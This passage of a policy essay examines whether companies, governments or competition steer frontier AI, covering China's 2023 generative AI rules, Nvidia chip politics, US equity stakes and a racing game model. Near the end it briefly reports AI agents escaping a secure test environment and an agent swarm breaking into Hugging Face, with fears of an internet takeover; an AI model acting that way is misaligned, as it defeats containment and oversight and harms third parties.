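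Lieberthal acknowledged that the theory rested mainly on interviews in economic agencies, one of six groups of Chinese bureaucracies and the easiest for foreigners to study. He also did not think the top leaders were helpless. Xi has since concentrated authority, and the Japan Forum on International Relations notes that some scholars now want to replace the theory. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* proposes "flexible authoritarianism" for foreign policy, in which leaders set broad goals and let state bodies act freely within unwritten limits. If this also describes AI, companies have freedom to act because the leaders allow it, and the leaders can withdraw it.

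### How the 2023 rules became softer

The CAC's rules on generative AI are the best-documented case of bargaining. The regulator published a draft in April 2023, three months before the final text. The table combines comparisons from Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and the law firm Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023).

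| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve it |
| Scope | Services for "the public", without a definition | Exempts research and use that is not offered to the public |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent the model from producing it again within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it |
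| Users | Providers must check real identities and may not profile users from what they type | Both requirements removed |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations | No separate fines, though other laws still provide for penalties |

The change on training data mattered most. Developers train large language models on billions of pieces of text, mostly from the internet, and no company could guarantee that all of it is true. *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, published by the German think tank MERICS, ranks the rules among the most heavily amended in the regulator's history.

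Comments from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk appear to have influenced the final text, according to Sun and Zeng. Legal experts and research institutes linked to the industry ministry also pressed for changes. The CAC issued the final version with six other agencies, including the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency, and in new articles they promised to encourage innovation. This is roughly what Lieberthal's theory would predict, since companies that disliked a censor's draft found allies in ministries responsible for growth.

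The companies still had to register public chatbots and keep them within political limits. Inspectors gained the right to demand the actual training data and algorithms, not just the descriptions the draft had asked for. The government also had its own reasons to soften the rules, since American chip controls had begun to hurt Chinese labs. But the CAC had put its first preferences in writing in April, and by July most of the demands that engineers considered impossible were gone. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this was due to the companies and how much to rival ministries.

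### Sheehan and Zhang

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, found a similar pattern in two earlier sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and on AI-generated media. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers:

1. Economic, social and technological conditions create a need for rules and limit the options.
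2. Xi's views and Party ideology affect how officials understand the problem.
3. Academics, journalists and companies propose solutions or try to weaken them.
4. Ministries and Party bodies write the rules.

Proposals often move back and forth between these layers. Xi sets the general direction but does not appear to write specific AI rules. Companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

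Journalists and the public can also influence the rules, however. In 2020 a magazine article described how scheduling algorithms pushed food delivery workers to take dangerous risks. The article caused a public outcry, and within about a year the draft rules on algorithms included protections for these workers, which the delivery companies presumably did not want. Both sets of rules also began with the Party's worries about online content. Companies seem to have influenced the content of the rules more than the decision to make them.

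The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang is more doubtful that leniency lasts. In her account, Chinese regulators leave an industry alone while it grows, suddenly become strict, and then relax again (summarized in The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*). Alibaba and Tencent grew under loose rules until the 2020 crackdown. AI also had a loose period, from 2017 to early 2020, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era".

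Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the 2023 rules did little to protect the public and mainly signaled to the industry that the government wanted growth. The state is an investor in AI, a source of data and a major customer, so it has little reason to be strict. In Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang adds that the last crackdown scared off investors and seems to have strengthened the largest companies. In her account, companies have a lot of freedom when regulation is loose, but officials decide when to tighten it. She also warns that lax rules could lead to AI accidents or even disasters, which might well start the next crackdown.

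### Nvidia chips or domestic ones

Chips are a useful test of who steers because AI companies and the government want different things. The companies want the best chips they can get, usually Nvidia's. The government wants them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers so that China depends less on the United States.

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The next month, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, although several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Reuters reported in November that new data centers with state funding could use only domestic AI chips.

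In 2026 the dispute moved to the H200, a much stronger chip. Chinese customs first held it back. In January officials approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent*, but the conditions were so restrictive that buyers did not immediately place orders. Particle.news' *China Approves First Batch of Nvidia H200 AI Chips for Internet Giants* reports that regulators encouraged or required buyers to buy domestic chips as well. Months later Nvidia had still shipped none to the about ten Chinese buyers Washington had cleared, and the US commerce secretary blamed Beijing (The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*).

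Officials eased their position in the summer, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000 (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage without giving up on self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 chips each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*).

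In September the industry ministry asked companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation chips they wanted. ByteDance wanted about a million because Huawei and other domestic suppliers could not meet its needs, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). By October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million, at a total list price above $35 billion (*China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026)). Nvidia warned that it might not be able to deliver them.

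Some Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad until new American rules restricted this in November (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance then began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget of at least 30 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance planned to rely more on chips they design themselves.

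Beijing had strong power to block chip imports. For months it kept companies from importing chips they badly wanted, and 10,000 chips each is very little for ByteDance or Tencent. But a year of official pressure did not change what the companies wanted. They rented chips abroad and ordered as many as they could once officials relented, and their largest reported move toward domestic chips followed American restrictions, not Chinese ones. Officials relented as the shortage worsened, which suggests that the companies' needs influenced policy.

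Parts of the state wanted Nvidia chips too. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices and similar documents and found over $3 billion of Chinese projects involving restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. Some of the projects were only plans, so the total overstates the value of the chips delivered. Still, it is hard to call buying Nvidia chips defiance by private companies when public bodies were doing the same.

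### Who chose open weights

Chinese labs release most of the world's largest open-weight models. No policy document required a company to give away its best model, though many people assume that Beijing told the labs to release them. The government has long favored open-source software in general, and its 2017 AI plan listed openness among its principles. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and Nye and Sun acknowledge that this went well beyond official policy. The government first promised direct support for open-source AI communities in its March 2026 annual work report.

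The labs had commercial reasons to release open models. They were less well known than American labs, and foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run an open model on their own servers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that openness helps attract talented people. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued instead that closed models would stay ahead, and Baidu kept its best models closed until June 2025, months after DeepSeek's success. Nothing public suggests that officials punished Baidu for waiting or ordered it to change course.

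Open weights are the best example of companies choosing a direction and the state following. By 2026, releasing open weights had become partly the state's own policy. Jernite and colleagues write that Chinese industrial policy now treats open release as infrastructure to organize. Abandoning open release would now be harder for a lab than adopting it was.

### Proactive alignment

Nye and Sun, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, interpret much of this evidence the opposite way. They argue that Chinese companies practice "proactive alignment", which means complying with the state's goals before being told to. Older companies learned to do this from the crackdown, while newer ones such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have practiced it from the start.

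In their account, DeepSeek's independence from investors was a form of alignment, because it kept out foreign venture capital and removed pressure for quick profits. High-Flyer also had political reasons to move into AI. The public disliked computerized trading, regulators were paying more attention to it, and in February 2024 the exchanges censured a leading fund. Zhipu trained models on Huawei chips before any explicit order to do so. Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan of spending on cloud computing and AI one week after Xi's February 2025 meeting with entrepreneurs.

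The state can reward this behavior because it controls scarce resources. Local governments hand out vouchers for computing time. Shanghai alone announced 6 billion yuan in vouchers in 2025, covering up to the full rental cost for some companies. Nye and Sun think a company that does not publicly support official goals risks losing such subsidies, along with state contracts and regulatory approval.

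The mechanism is plausible, but several of their examples have simpler explanations. The United States had put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025, so the company needed Chinese chips whatever the Party wanted. American cloud companies were also spending heavily on AI, and Alibaba is unlikely to have drawn up a plan of that size in a week. High-Flyer bought its chips from Nvidia, which fits poorly with a goal of technological self-reliance. If companies count as aligned both when they follow policy and when they go beyond it, almost any profitable decision can support the theory.

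The chip purchases fit poorly with Nye and Sun's further claim that alignment with official goals now comes first and profit follows. A company with those priorities would have bought as many Huawei chips as it could and asked for few from Nvidia, but ByteDance wanted a million Nvidia chips. It waited for permission, but obeying an import restriction is ordinary compliance and doesn't require guessing what officials want.

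Telling the two readings apart would require a case where official preferences change but commercial incentives do not. Officials have already discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models. If they began to hint that they wanted fewer open releases, labs that proactively align with official preferences would close their next models before any rule appeared, even if they lost foreign users. Labs that are steering would keep releasing open models and lobby against a rule until they received an order.

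Comparing companies would also help. MiniMax earns much of its revenue abroad, while Zhipu sells mainly to Chinese businesses and public bodies. If Zhipu follows official priorities much more closely than MiniMax when both face the same market, the reason is probably that Zhipu depends on the state. Records of a founder rejecting a more profitable plan for political reasons would be stronger evidence. Such records seldom become public in China, though MiniMax and Zhipu now have to publish accounts and risk disclosures for their shareholders in Hong Kong.

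## The case that state and corporate power are merging

Some observers think companies and governments are no longer separate enough for one to lead and the other to follow, as the views described so far assume. The US government now owns part of Intel and has claimed a share of Nvidia's sales to China, while Chinese state funds own parts of several leading labs. In their view, asking whether companies or governments hold power over AI is a mistake, because the two increasingly profit from each other's success.

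In May 2025, Bremmer argued that some Silicon Valley leaders had stopped trying to escape the American state and were trying to capture it. They needed government support to develop frontier technologies on a large scale, and competition with China had made state power more valuable to whoever controlled it. Less than four years earlier, Bremmer had described technology companies as rivals of the state.

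Bremmer's main example of this merger was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies. Musk removed civil servants and collected government data while still running his own companies, including the AI lab xAI. Bremmer feared a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve a small technology elite. He also suggested, without giving evidence, that xAI might be using confidential government data to develop its models.

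Bremmer thinks the American and Chinese systems are converging in practice, in that both put power, efficiency and control ahead of consent and accountability. He thinks different sides lead, with a few companies and their leaders holding extraordinary power in the United States and Chinese companies serving the Party. His claim of convergence is mainly about what citizens experience, and it could be true whoever steers AI in each country.

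Musk left government at the end of May 2025, within weeks of the article. He quarreled publicly with Trump over a tax bill, and Trump threatened to cancel federal contracts with Musk's companies. Musk's authority over agencies had depended on Trump's favor, but SpaceX's contracts were safer because NASA and the Pentagon had few other ways to get people and satellites into orbit.

Others have moved between industry and government less dramatically. Michael Kratsios was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, worked for the AI company Scale AI, and returned in 2025 to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Paul Nakasone moved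 in the other direction, joining OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after retiring as head of the National Security Agency.

These moves probably help companies' assumptions spread through government, and government's assumptions spread through companies. But an official recruited from the industry does not necessarily side with every company in it. David Sacks, who came from venture capital, defended the directive that shut down Anthropic's models.

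### Singh and Reuel's framework

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) present a framework in which companies and states can each strengthen or weaken the other. This gives four kinds of interaction, and they illustrate each with a case. Most research treats companies and states as adversaries, so that one gains power only when the other loses it. Singh and Reuel argue that this leaves out half of the interactions, those in which one side strengthens the other.

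| Interaction | Case |
|---|---|
| A company weakens a state | Russian operatives used Meta's platforms, where algorithms choose what people see, to interfere in American elections |
| A state weakens companies | The European Union's AI Act imposes safety and transparency requirements on developers |
| A company strengthens a state | DeepSeek's models support Chinese government services and surveillance, and censor political subjects |
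| A state strengthens companies | The Trump administration repealed Biden's main order on AI and promoted Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of data centers |

Stargate's founding investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. The American government contributed mainly political support, though Singh and Reuel in one place mistakenly describe the project as Energy Department spending.

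The categories also overlap. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state by supplying it, but official use also brings DeepSeek customers and prestige. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they cannot measure how much power either side gains, and that they leave out how the other side later responds. That response matters in their own Meta case, where Facebook and Instagram gave Russians a place for dissent outside the Kremlin's control, until Russia banned both in 2022.

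The framework's main contribution is to show that a company and a state can gain power at the same time, often over people outside their relationship. It does not help much in judging which would win a disagreement.

### Party-state capitalism

*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) gives the most developed account of state and corporate power merging in China. It distinguishes party-state capitalism from ordinary state capitalism, in which a government uses ownership, cheap credit and industrial policy mainly to develop the economy. Under party-state capitalism, political control and the Party's survival come before growth. The paper dates the start of this change to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, before Xi Jinping took power.

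They identify two main signs of the new system. The Party has expanded its presence inside companies, through party cells and through state investors that buy small stakes in private businesses. It also expects political loyalty from companies and their owners. The property developer Ren Zhiqiang received an 18-year sentence for corruption in 2020 after calling Xi "a clown."

State shareholding grew quickly during the 2015 stock market crash, when Chinese regulators had a group of state funds buy more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares to stop the fall. These funds eventually owned shares in half of all listed companies. Laws also added obligations, including one that has required every Chinese organization to assist national intelligence work since 2017.

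Pearson and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell where the party-state ends and a company begins, and that foreign governments therefore treat Chinese companies as security threats and restrict them. The restrictions make China's leaders feel less secure, so they tighten their control further. American restrictions on Chinese AI companies fit this pattern.

The merging described here is mostly the Party entering companies, whereas Bremmer worried about executives entering the American government. Party-state capitalism is therefore fairly close to the view that the Party directs China's companies, with more emphasis on how ownership makes this possible.

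### The US government as a shareholder

In early August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign from the chipmaker over his past investments in Chinese companies. About two weeks later, after meeting Tan, Trump announced that Intel would give the government a 10 percent stake. Trump told reporters that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job", according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025).

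Under the terms Intel published, the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake in the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants the government had already awarded under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military.

The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. The warrant makes selling the factories less attractive to Intel's other shareholders, which gives the government slight influence over the company's strategy.

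Intel also gained from the deal. A company filing shows that the Commerce Department released it from most of its obligations under the earlier grant agreement. The department also gave up the right to reclaim grants it had already paid. Trump clearly had power over whether Intel issued the shares, since it is hard to imagine the company offering them without his pressure. But he used that power to obtain an investment that left Tan and Intel's other managers in charge.

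Many similar deals followed. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion between January 2025 and the end of July 2026. By October the government had stakes in 40 companies, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). No agency publishes an official list, and *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) found that the stakes appear in no budget document and have no watchdog.

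Many of these companies work in minerals or energy, but some make chips or chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 the administration moved to take a $150 million stake in xLight, a laser startup. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that the department signed letters of intent in July 2026 to provide $874 million to seven chip companies in exchange for minority stakes, with up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries. Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped design the CHIPS Act, had said after the Intel deal that Congress never intended the law to be used for taking stakes in companies.

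The closest American equivalent of a Chinese golden share is the one the US government holds in US Steel. It lets the government veto certain business decisions, as the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* notes. None of the chip deals described here gives officials that kind of control, and none involves a company that develops frontier models.

### A share of chip sales

The government has also taken a share of chip companies' sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips there in exchange for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) quotes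 Trump as saying he wanted a payment "because I'm giving you a release".

That deal covered Nvidia's H20, which Trump called obsolete. Caixin's *U.S. to Allow Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China With 25% Cut* (2025) reports that in December he agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. TechInformed reported that the chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, where the government would collect its share as an import tax before they went on to China. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In early 2026 the White House imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

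24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA’s Huge China Win, But Tariff Could Ruin It* (2026) reports that by March Huang was saying Nvidia had licenses and orders for many Chinese customers and was restarting production. Beijing then held up the imports for months, so the tariff had probably raised little money by the summer.

The arrangement gives the government a conflict of interest even if the sums are small. The Commerce Department is supposed to refuse exports that endanger national security, but the government now earns money only when it approves a sale. Approval also gives Nvidia a market, and this shared interest makes it harder for officials and members of Congress who want stricter controls to win the argument.

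### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, helped smuggle them to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

On November 17 Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump repeatedly urged the board to reinstate him, and on November 23 the company announced that the directors had voted unanimously to do so. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board said its meetings with Huang and input from "senior levels" of the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk.

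Trump was blunter about his role, telling CNBC, "I convinced them." He said the directors had asked for national security assurances and that the government had provided them. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent that day. Trump benefited personally, since he held Nvidia stock worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025 (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). The White House says outside advisers manage his investments without his direction.

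It is hard to say how much power Trump had over the decision, because the falling share price also gave the directors a strong reason to change their minds. Trump admitted that it had made them much easier to persuade than a week and a half earlier. But they also needed assurance that Huang was not a security risk, which only the government could credibly give. If it had refused, Huang would probably have stayed out. The episode fits the merging view well, since a president lobbied a private board to rehire an ally and the board justified its decision with the government's assurances.

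Congress was much less friendly. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew." At the same hearing, Huang apologized and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned in 2024 of the investigation into Megaspeed, but that Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. He said Nvidia followed export rules but could not control where computer makers' products ended up.

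Senators also called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to continue if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The president and the committee both acted for the American state, but they wanted different things from Nvidia.

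### State investment funds in China

Chinese governments invest in technology largely through guidance funds. A ministry, province or city provides part of the money, other public and private investors add more, and a professional manager chooses the companies. In 2013 the industry ministry tested the model by appointing two private firms to manage such funds, according to Pearson and colleagues. By the end of 2023 there were about 2,000 guidance funds, with a combined fundraising target of roughly 12 trillion yuan ($1.7 trillion). Investors had committed a little over half of that amount, and most of the money committed went to industries other than AI.

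China's national AI fund, which began in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). One of its backers, the latest national chip fund, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Alibaba's planned spending on cloud computing and AI is larger than either fund, and the American government paid slightly more for its Intel shares than the national AI fund holds.

All of China's five leading start-up labs except MiniMax have known state shareholders. In March 2025, for example, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included state funds in Hangzhou. It then raised 500 million from a state-owned company in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu.

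Cities usually want something local in return for investing, such as an office, jobs or a data center. Three cities that invest in one lab within a month seem more likely to be competing for a promising company than following a single plan. Even so, the investments give officials a financial interest in the labs' success, which is one of Zhang's explanations for lenient regulation.

### When interests part

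Mutual benefit is weak evidence about power, because it does not show which partner would prevail in a conflict. Anthropic had supplied the American military and given government testers access to its models, but the Pentagon still blacklisted it and the Commerce Department still shut down two of its products. Chinese officials let Ant Group grow for years before stopping its share sale. Sometimes the government has been the more dependent partner, as when American forces kept using Claude after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

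The American and Chinese systems differ most when a partnership breaks down. An American company can sue the government before judges whom the president cannot dismiss, as Anthropic did. Chinese law also lets companies sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Party. For more than a week, Nvidia's board rejected the president's wishes without any known punishment, and senators could question his ally in public. It is hard to imagine China's legislature publicly questioning an executive whom Xi had just endorsed.

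Even in the United States, "merging" describes only some relationships between government and companies. Nvidia and Intel have grown closer to the Trump administration, while Anthropic has spent much of 2026 in conflict with it. California has regulated the same labs that the White House wanted to leave unregulated. An alliance between one president and a few favored companies is narrower than a merger of state and corporate power, and the next president could end it.

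People who think state and corporate power are merging can reply that legal rights matter little if companies are afraid to use them. The 15 percent payment had a doubtful legal basis, but Nvidia and AMD agreed to it instead of going to court, presumably because they needed licenses from the same government. The government and companies can also disagree over terms and still protect each other from everyone else. On this account, the important conflict is between them and the public, which cannot find a list of the government's shareholdings or read the framework that officials use to review frontier models.

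This reply is convincing about accountability, but it does not settle the original question. Huang and Trump still had to bargain over the government's share, and someone still had to decide whether Intel kept its factories. The smuggling investigation will be a good test of how far state and corporate power have merged. Strict enforcement could reduce Nvidia's sales, lower the value of the president's shares and embarrass officials who approved exports. If prosecutors and the Commerce Department enforce the rules against Nvidia anyway, that would show the government can still act against a company whose success benefits it.

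## The case that competition steers both companies and governments

Other observers think that neither companies nor governments steer frontier AI, because each of them fears falling behind. The views described so far all assume that someone is in charge, though they disagree about who. A chief executive who thinks the work is moving too fast expects rivals to continue if her company stops, and a president expects the same of a foreign power. On this view, replacing these leaders would change the pace little. A lab could control its own training schedule completely and still have almost no power, in Dahl's sense, over how soon someone builds a dangerous model.

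### A game with two companies

A simple game theory model shows how this could happen. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for a lab, counting both profit and safety.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

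If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A government can change the result by penalizing any company that races. With a penalty of F, racing is worth 4 − F against a rival that slows and 2 − F against a rival that races.

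- If F is greater than 2, racing alone brings less than 2 and racing against a racing rival brings less than 0. Slowing is now better whatever the rival does.
- If F is between 1 and 2, the best choice depends on the rival. With a penalty of 1.5, racing alone brings 2.5, which is worse than the 3 from slowing together. But racing against a racing rival brings 0.5, which is better than the 0 from slowing alone. Each company should slow only if it thinks the chance that the other will slow is greater than 2 − F, which is one half in this example.
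- If F is less than 1, racing is still always better.

Real labs make this choice again with every new model, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each lab slows as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. A lab that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. It gains nothing on average by doing so if there is always at least an even chance of another round. This works only if the labs can see what their rivals are doing. It also works badly if they expect whichever company automates AI research first to pull permanently ahead, because then there may be few rounds left.

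### Two governments in the same position

The US government could penalize Anthropic and OpenAI for racing, but it cannot fine DeepSeek for training a model in China, and Beijing cannot fine OpenAI. If one government slows its own companies and the other does not, its country gets the 0 in the table. No higher authority can penalize both governments.

Washington can hurt Chinese labs by withholding chips, but this gives Beijing little reason to slow down, because the labs lose the chips whether they race or not. To change Beijing's choice, Washington would have to offer chips in return for slower development and then check that development had slowed.

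Both governments have loosened rules at least partly because they feared falling behind, as with Trump's June 2026 order and China's 2023 rules on generative AI.

### Anthropic's promises to pause

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI largely over safety, committed in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, which is the reasoning the game predicts.

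A few months later the Anthropic Institute, the company's arm for researching AI's effects on society, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It argued that a pause by one company alone would only change which company was in front, and could let the least cautious developers catch up.

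If Anthropic means this, its payoffs differ from those in the table, which would lead a company to race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed. Anthropic's stated position fits the game with a penalty between 1 and 2, in which each company will slow if it trusts the other to do so. Lack of trust would then be the main obstacle, and inspections could help a lot even without heavy fines. But the institute's conditions for a pause were demanding. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

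No lab paused after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month halt in 2023, although tens of thousands of people signed its letter. But companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Competition evidently allows short delays, particularly after an embarrassing failure. A lab that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would be much stronger evidence against the view that competition steers companies.

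### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer as AI did more of the work of building AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He hoped that slower progress would buy an extra year or two for safety research, and proposed three steps:

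1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

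OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI rents data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". According to Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join a slowdown pact. Hoffman doubted that such competitive executives could keep to one. In the game, a single large lab that refuses to join gives all the others a reason to race.

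Altman's quick promise is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy a competitor's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he encourages this by asking people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff and customers can reward caution, a possibility the table leaves out. But giving evaluators desks and badges barely slows a lab down, and nobody has yet matched a competitor's substantial delay.

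Critics thought Amodei's proposal served Anthropic's interests. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it would concentrate economic and technological power in the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were pushing labs toward bad outcomes, but objected to letting the company that was winning the race set its speed. The objection is reasonable because real companies are not equals, as the table assumes the two companies are. A leader gains more from freezing everyone's position than a third-place company does, so it may favor a slowdown even if it cares little about safety.

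It is too early to say whether the calls had much effect. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. In June, Felstead had cited METR's earlier figure of roughly four months. Companies probably trained most of the models behind the newer estimate before Amodei's essay appeared, so the estimate is weak evidence of the essay's effect. The White House accord of September 29 did not limit the pace of AI development.

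### The antitrust dispute

Amodei also asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation among the labs, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors legally discuss certain safety measures. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The European Union could not offer an equivalent waiver because it had abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

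Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Even if a court weighed benefits and harms, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Felstead points to a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

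The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause:

- Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement, but a lab that pauses alone achieves little.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests its models and can trigger a pause. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test can still stop another lab's work.
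- The labs formally promise each other to pause. This carries the most risk.

Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. In the game, the threat of lawsuits lowers the value of slowing together. If each lab expected lawsuits to reduce its payoff by more than 1, slowing together would be worth less to it than the 2 it gets when both race.

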